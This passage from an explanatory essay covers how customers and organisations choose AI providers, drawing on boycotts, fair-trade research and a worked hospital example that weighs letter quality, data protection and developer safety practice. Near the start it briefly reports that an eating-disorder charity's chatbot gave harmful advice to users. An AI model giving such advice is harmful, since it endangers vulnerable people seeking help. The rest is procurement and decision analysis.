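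Four disputes ended within a year. In one, students in the UK forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their exam grades. In another, a charity for people with eating disorders shut down a chatbot that had given harmful advice. In all four, the harm was immediate and traceable to one organisation's decision, and the organisation had an easy alternative, such as teachers' assessments in the case of the exam grades.

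Campaigns failed when the harm had not yet happened and the demand threatened something the company considered essential. Google's staff helped end the company's work on Project Maven, a military AI programme, but could not stop Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government that prevents Google from withdrawing its services. A 2023 open letter asking all developers to pause the training of more powerful models also failed, despite wide publicity.

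The ChatGPT boycott had some features of both groups. The surveillance that users feared had not happened, but they could blame one company for one contract, and OpenAI could meet part of the complaint by adding a few sentences. Customers who want a developer to test for biological weapons or delay a launch are asking for something more expensive, to prevent a harm that may be years away. Pi and colleagues' findings suggest that these customers will find it harder to get what they want.

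Organisations also often agree to change and then delay. Pi and colleagues describe a settlement with the US state of Idaho that had still not been fully carried out nine years later, and they advise campaigners to treat enforcement as a separate stage of their work. Customers who left OpenAI over its first contract would need a way to find out whether the revised one has made any difference.

### How buying from careful developers could reward care

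The best argument for choosing careful developers relies on close competition. If two assistants do the same work at a similar price, even a slight preference for the more careful company can decide the sale. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hospitals have almost no preference between two assistants and would otherwise split evenly. If all 100 decide on safety grounds, the careful developer gains 50 customers and its rival loses 50, even if the other 900 hospitals ignore safety. The card data support one part of this argument by showing that consumers increasingly see the leading services as substitutes.

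Customers can also make it cheaper for a company to keep a principle. When Anthropic lost its military work, new subscribers replaced some of the lost income. Other developers could see that Anthropic had attracted many smaller customers by refusing a powerful one.

Ethical concerns have influenced what people buy in other markets, at least when buyers could see what they were paying for. In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) tested labels on coffee in 26 American supermarkets. Sales of two popular coffees rose by almost 10% when they carried a Fair Trade label instead of a plain one. Raising the price of the more expensive labelled coffee by 8% left its sales steady, but raising the price of the cheaper one by 9% reduced its sales by 30%.

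This experiment measured real purchases, so it is stronger evidence than a survey about hypothetical subscriptions. It suggests that a minority of customers will pay more for ethical production, while price-conscious customers will not. But the coffee's label was based on outside inspection and an established standard, which AI developers still lack.

### Whether customers reward care or only the appearance of it

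Buyers who can't inspect a developer's work may end up rewarding good publicity. During the February boycott, for example, Claude reached the top of the app store four days after Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's request was front-page news, while the policy change was in a long document that few subscribers would have read. Customers were rewarding a real commitment, since Anthropic had suffered consequences for keeping its two limits. But their money supported the whole company, and Anthropic had no way to tell whether they would have objected to the weaker promise.

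Besides attracting customers, a good reputation can help a developer recruit staff and influence laws, even if it rests on only one part of the developer's conduct. Developers therefore have a reason to spend on the safety and ethics measures that customers notice. For example, a promise about military use is more likely to make headlines than better protection for model parameters.

The better the evidence buyers use, the more their choices reward good practice rather than good marketing. For example, a hospital that switches providers because of an outside audit, not an advertisement, rewards the work the auditors examined. Buyers can also write to both the company they leave and the one they choose, explaining which practice decided their choice and what would change their minds. This takes little effort, and the companies then don't have to guess why the customer switched.

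### Whether the money speeds up the race

A more basic objection is that all the leading developers use their income to build more powerful models. A careful company that attracts more customers can buy more computing power, which pressures its rivals to move faster. Someone who thinks the race is the main danger could reasonably conclude that paying even the most careful company makes matters worse.

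Some evidence suggests that enthusiasm for one assistant doesn't reduce the use of others. A study summarised by the University of Maryland covered app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major product launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole market, with little sign that one leading model took users from another. Downloads of Google's Gemini also rose by 9% during the Pentagon dispute, although Google had no part in it. If a boycott brings new people to AI while most existing users stay, total spending on AI may rise.

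Competition can also reward harmful conduct. *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, a working paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, argues that more competition makes things worse when companies earn money by watching and manipulating people. In that case, having more providers to choose from would help only if customers based their choice on these practices.

For many buyers, the objection is more relevant to how much AI they buy than to which company they buy it from. If a hospital is going to use an assistant anyway, its choice of provider only affects which developer it funds. If it worries about the race, it can ask whether an older, cheaper or open-weight model would be good enough for discharge letters. Buying less reduces the money going to the companies at the front, while moving the same budget to a more careful company doesn't.

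### Whether purchasing distracts from regulation

Unlike customers, a law can bind a developer's competitors. If people feel they have dealt with AI safety by choosing the right subscription, they may put less effort into demanding rules, and developers may argue that the market is already solving the problem.

Research on climate policy gives this concern some support. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found in six experiments that people were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also support a painless measure, enrolling households in green electricity by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

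By contrast, Willis and Schor (2012), in *Does Changing a Light Bulb Lead to Changing the World?*, found that Americans who shopped according to their values were also more politically active. This counts against the idea that most of them shop instead of taking part in politics. It doesn't show that ethical shopping makes people active, because the same people may be inclined to do both.

The two findings are compatible. People seem more likely to keep supporting stronger measures when they have a modest view of what a purchase can achieve, so campaigns that exaggerate what cancelling a subscription can do may cause more harm than those that admit its limits. Law also helped produce some of the lasting changes in Pi and colleagues' cases. For example, survivors of faked sexual images campaigned alongside advocacy groups until Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which applies to companies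 whether or not their customers care about the issue.

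## Combining the evidence into a choice

Whatever effect a purchase has on the industry, the buyer still has to pick a provider, and the evidence often conflicts. One company may write the best letters while another has accepted the more thorough audit. If a committee reads everything and goes by its overall impression, a memorable demonstration can count for more than it should. *Multi-criteria analysis* (Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues, 2009), a British government manual, sets out an order of work for such decisions. Adapted to AI providers, it looks like this:

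1. State the aims of the purchase, including any concern for people outside the organisation.
2. Set minimum conditions that capability cannot buy back, and name the evidence that would settle each one.
3. Drop every provider that fails a condition.
4. Score and compare the rest.
5. Vary the weights to see whether the order changes.
6. Run a trial.
7. Record the reasons and the date of the next review.

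The aims come first because starting from a list of products tends to narrow what buyers ask for. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research showing that organisations often consider too few criteria and decide better when they consider more. The manual suggests asking what would distinguish a good choice from a bad one, and finds that most decisions need between six and twenty criteria.

Public bodies have less freedom than private buyers to choose their criteria. The EU's procurement directive (2014) requires award criteria to relate to the subject of the contract, so a public hospital in Europe should take legal advice before it scores a developer's lobbying or military sales.

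### Four providers and a misleading total

In an invented example, a hospital wants an assistant that drafts accurate discharge letters and keeps patients' data safe. It would also prefer to buy from a developer that takes care over dangerous abilities. It scores four providers from 0 to 100, where 0 is the worst performance it could expect from any provider and 100 the best:

| Provider | Letter quality (40%) | Fit with hospital software (20%) | Data protection (20%) | Developer's safety practice (20%) | Weighted total |
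|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 100 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 68 |
| Ash | 80 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 64 |
| Birch | 50 | 50 | 80 | 80 | 62 |
| Cedar | 40 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 |

Elm has the highest weighted total, although it insists on training its models on patients' records. A weighted total lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. That is reasonable for some pairs of criteria, since doctors can put up with an awkward screen if the letters are good. But good letters don't make it acceptable to hand over patients' records for training, so the hospital needs a minimum condition that rules out Elm before anyone adds up the scores.

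Minimum conditions have faults too. A cut-off on a continuous scale is often arbitrary. For example, if the hospital required a C+ from the Future of Life Institute, it would reject OpenAI for falling 0.02 of a point short. Several conditions together can also exclude most providers. If 70% of providers meet each of five unrelated conditions, only about 17% meet all five.

As with a test's pass mark, it matters when buyers set a cut-off. *Multi-criteria analysis* accepts cut-offs that buyers set independently, for reasons that would normally rule an option out, but warns of hidden bias when buyers set them after seeing the scores.

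Conditions work best when a provider either meets them or doesn't, as with a signed agreement not to train on patients' data. A condition can also offer alternatives, such as supplying a full security audit report or letting the hospital's own staff inspect the provider's systems. A requirement belongs on the list only if the hospital would reject a provider for failing that one requirement, even if the provider were the best at everything else. Otherwise, the hospital should score it.

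### What the weights do

With Elm gone, the hospital can also drop Cedar, because Birch does at least as well on every criterion. That leaves Ash on 64 and Birch on 62.

*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) describes a trade-off as how much a buyer must gain on one objective to make up for losing on another. The weights in the table imply such trade-offs, even if the committee did not notice them. For example, Ash's 30-point lead in letter quality adds 12 points to its total, while Birch's 50-point lead in safety practice adds only 10.

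Many committees choose weights by asking how important each criterion is, which gives misleading results. The British government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) explains why, using the example of a family buying a car. Safety matters a great deal to them, but if all the cars they are considering are about equally safe, it can't help them choose and should get little weight. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which people who rated importance directly failed to adjust for how much the options differed.

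The remedy is swing weighting. The hospital imagines each criterion, such as letter quality or safety practice, going from worst to best, and decides which improvement it would value most. It gives that improvement 100 points, rates the others against it, and converts the points to percentages.

A two-point lead is unreliable even when the weights have been chosen carefully. If the hospital has overrated Ash's letters by 10 points, Ash loses 4 points and falls behind. A small change in the weights has the same effect. If the hospital gives safety practice more weight and reduces the other three weights in proportion, Birch overtakes Ash once safety practice counts for more than about 23%, and the committee could not justify choosing 20% over 25%. The government guidance has a similar case, in which one option leads by 85 to 78.5 when the main criterion's weight is 50%, but loses by 82.5 to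 83 when it is 60%.

When the ranking changes this easily, more precise scores won't help. The committee now knows that it disagrees about how to weigh better letters against a more careful developer, and it can discuss that directly.

Adding scores also assumes that the value of one criterion doesn't depend on another. *Multi-criteria analysis* gives the example of a trifle, which nobody judges by adding up the jelly, custard and sponge. Similarly, a detailed log of an assistant's actions is worth much more if the assistant can send letters by itself. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) advises listening for people who say "it depends" when scoring. If they do, the hospital can merge the two criteria.

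Double counting is hard to spot in assessments of AI providers because much of the evidence comes from the same documents. Suppose the hospital gives a 10% weight to each of the Future of Life Institute's grade for safety frameworks, SaferAI's score and the provider's answers about its framework. All three are based on one published policy, so 30% of the result depends on it. Public capability tests can also be counted more than once, since Hudson acknowledges that a single benchmark can influence several scores in the bank's method. The hospital can record the original source of each score and merge scores that share a source.

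### What the safer provider has to be worth

The table leaves out price on purpose. The Government Analysis Function recommends scoring the benefits first and comparing them with cost afterwards. British departments may use weighted scores only to narrow a long list. For the shortlist, they have to compare costs with benefits or effectiveness.

The hospital can do the same with Ash and Birch. Suppose Ash's better letters save doctors five minutes each on 24,000 letters a year. That is 2,000 hours, worth $200,000 at $100 an hour, and the two products cost the same. Suppose also that a serious incident, such as a large leak of patients' records, would cost the hospital $5 million. Birch then pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of an incident by at least

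$200,000 ÷ $5,000,000 = 4 percentage points,

for example from 6% to 2%.

This is a break-even analysis. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) recommends it to regulators who can't put a figure on a benefit. They work out how large the benefit would have to be and then judge whether that is plausible. A rough limit is sometimes enough. If the hospital is confident that the yearly risk with Ash is below 4%, even a provider with no risk couldn't justify the cost on these grounds.

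The result depends heavily on who pays for the incident. If insurance would cover $4 million of the loss, the hospital's own share is $1 million and the required reduction rises to 20 percentage points. But the hospital's policy may exclude AI-related damage, so the hospital should check it before calculating. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to add such exclusions to company policies.

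### Why nobody can supply the 4%

Public evidence rarely shows whether one provider's incident rate is 4 percentage points lower than another's. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 6% and 2%, a researcher would need nearly 400 similar hospitals using each provider for a year, all reporting every incident. Both providers would probably replace their models before the year was over.

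Even insurers, whose business is estimating such chances, struggle to do so for AI. According to CSIS, they lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large the losses are, and they can't see which models their clients use or whether the promised controls exist. CSIS proposes a national incident database to supply some of the missing data. Insurers do better when they can examine one narrow product. Munich Re, for example, insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself.

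Safety ratings don't fill the gap either, because much of what they cover has little to do with leaks of patients' records. The hospital would learn more about the risk of leaks from security audits, past breaches and its own tests.

When data are missing, Sunstein suggests setting upper and lower limits, comparing the case with others that already have a value, or stating the conditions under which the choice would be right. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, doubts that this kind of break-even analysis is as safe as it looks, because people who know too little to make an estimate may also know too little to set reliable limits. Farber also warns that they tend to ignore unlikely disasters and may become too confident in a subjective judgement.

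A rare disaster can greatly affect the hospital's calculation. If one incident in ten costs $50 million and the rest cost $5 million, the average cost is $9.5 million, and Birch needs to lower the risk by only about 2.1 percentage points. If a $50 million loss would close the hospital, the average is the wrong basis for the choice, and protection against such a loss belongs among the minimum conditions.

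### Adding concern for other people

So far the calculation includes only the hospital's own losses. If its board would pay $50,000 a year to buy from a more careful developer for the sake of people outside the hospital, Birch needs to save the hospital only the remaining $150,000, and the required reduction falls to 3 percentage points.

The board can also work backwards. If it guesses that Birch lowers the hospital's own risk by 1 percentage point, that reduction is worth $50,000 a year. Birch is then the better choice if the board values the wider effects at $150,000 or more. Board members can decide whether they do without knowing the chance of a biological attack. They could compare the amount with what the hospital already spends for similar reasons, for example on cleaner electricity.

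Governments make such judgements too. Sunstein describes a US rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. On most reasonable assumptions, its costs exceeded its measurable benefits by at least $200 million. The Department of Transportation went ahead partly because the victims were often small children, sometimes run over by their own parents, and it thought the standard value of a life left out some of that loss.

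The hospital's payment will change the developer's incentives only slightly and may not change its conduct at all. For buyers who care about results, that lowers the amount worth paying. Other buyers object to taking part in something they consider wrong, whatever difference their money makes. That objection has no obvious dollar value, so it works better as a minimum condition. In either case, a hospital that adds $50,000 for the developer's care should not also count that care in the weighted total.

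### The trial and the record

A trial can overturn the ranking, so the hospital should decide beforehand what result would make it switch to the runner-up. A few wards could use Birch for two months, with doctors approving every letter. Besides checking for errors, the hospital can measure how much time doctors save, since the $200,000 was only an estimate.

Open Contracting Partnership advises public buyers to keep detailed records of their criteria, scores and decisions. For this hospital, one page might be enough:

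> We chose Birch over Ash in March. Elm failed our condition on training data. Ash writes better letters, which we value at about $200,000 a year. We think Birch lowers our risk of a serious leak by 1 percentage point, but we have little evidence for this figure. We also value its developer's care at $150,000 a year. Two members preferred Ash. We would reconsider if Birch's developer weakened its safety framework. We will review the choice next February, or sooner if a model changes or a breach occurs.

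With such a record, the next committee won't mistake a guess for a finding, and the employee who watches for news about the provider will know which changes matter.

### A bank, a small firm and a person with an hour

The Government Analysis Function recommends basing the depth of an analysis mainly on the consequences of a poor decision.

A large bank can justify months of work on the two or three providers that remain after a first screening on public evidence. It will probably learn the most from the full security audit report, including the failures; a blind test of the finished product on the bank's own cases; and the provider's written answers about who can stop a release and what outside auditors have found. Someone outside the project should review the scoring, because the team that wants the tool has a reason to score generously.

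A 20-person accounting firm that pays $30 a month for each user spends $7,200 a year, so two days of one manager's time is enough. For small purchases, the Open Contracting Partnership suggests concentrating on standard security documents, clear commitments on service and support, and transparent costs. The firm would learn most from the business plan's terms on training and data retention, a test of two products on 50 past cases, and the way each provider handled its last serious incident. It can put the findings in a table and discuss them without assigning weights.

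An individual could divide an hour like this:

- **5 minutes:** write down anything that would rule a provider out.
- **15 minutes:** compare two assistants' rules on training, retention and human review, and find the settings that change them.
- **15 minutes:** give both assistants the same five real tasks, including one with a known answer.
- **15 minutes:** read the evidence behind a safety rating on the issue that matters most, ignoring the overall grade.
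- **5 minutes:** search for news about both companies since the date of that evidence.
- **5 minutes:** choose a monthly plan and put a review date in the calendar.

Someone with only ten minutes should spend them on the privacy settings, which take effect whichever company turns out to be more careful.

### When every provider fails a condition

In December 2026, a hospital that required a published outside audit of a developer's whole safety practice would probably have had to reject every large developer. It would then have had to find another option, go without, or relax the requirement.

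*Multi-criteria analysis* treats such a result as a reason to look for new options, perhaps by combining the strengths of existing ones. The hospital could run an open-weight model on its own machines for patients' letters and rent a more capable model for public leaflets. It could also keep writing letters without AI, and including that option from the start gives the hospital a baseline for judging any assistant.

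If the hospital relaxes the condition, it should do so for every provider, including those it has already dropped. The exception needs a named approver and an end date, and the contract can require the provider to complete an audit by then. The committee can check its motives by asking whether it would have made the same exception if only its least favourite provider had needed it. Conditions that come from the law or protect patients from serious harm should stay, even if that means the hospital buys nothing.

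Some conditions, such as avoiding all military work, can't be fully met. IMD argues that every AI vendor brings legal and political constraints, so buyers have to choose which constraints they can work with.

### When the more careful developer has the weaker model

A careful developer can still sell a model that does its job badly, and in a hospital, mistakes harm people. Suppose patients send 100 urgent messages a month, and Ash's software misses 2% of them while Birch's misses 5%. Choosing Birch would mean missing 36 more urgent messages a year. The hospital would have to weigh that serious and fairly predictable harm against a possible reduction in leaks or misuse.

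The hospital should first confirm that the gap is real. To distinguish 2% from 5% reliably, it would need about 600 urgent messages for each product. It can then ask whether people could catch the extra emergencies that Birch misses. If nurses read every message that Birch leaves unflagged and catch nine out of ten missed emergencies, the 36 extra misses fall to about four. But reading those messages takes time, and tired nurses may catch fewer.

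If nurses can't do this, the hospital should set a maximum miss rate and buy the product that meets it, even if it comes from the less careful developer. The hospital could still use Birch for discharge letters, where a doctor reads every draft and a weaker model would mostly take up more of the doctor's time. Using two providers means two contracts and two sets of checks, but it avoids putting patients at greater risk in order to buy from the more careful developer.

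### When somebody else has already chosen

Many people use whichever assistant their employer provides. A doctor who dislikes the choice shouldn't switch to a personal account for patients' notes, because personal accounts usually have weaker privacy terms. The doctor can leave out details the assistant doesn't need, turn off optional data sharing, and avoid the assistant for tasks where it makes mistakes. A report of a reproducible failure will probably influence the employer more than a general complaint, especially in the months before the contract comes up for renewal. The doctor can also ask who chose the provider, what conditions it had to meet and when the next review is due.

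A hospital is in a similar position when its records software comes with a built-in model. It can ask the software maker which model the product uses, whether customers can choose another, and whether they can switch the AI features off. If they can do neither, the hospital has to judge the product as a whole. Replacing a records system to avoid one AI model could cost far more than any difference between providers is worth, and could create new risks for patients. The hospital could instead join other customers in asking for a choice of model, and make that choice a condition the next time it buys records software.
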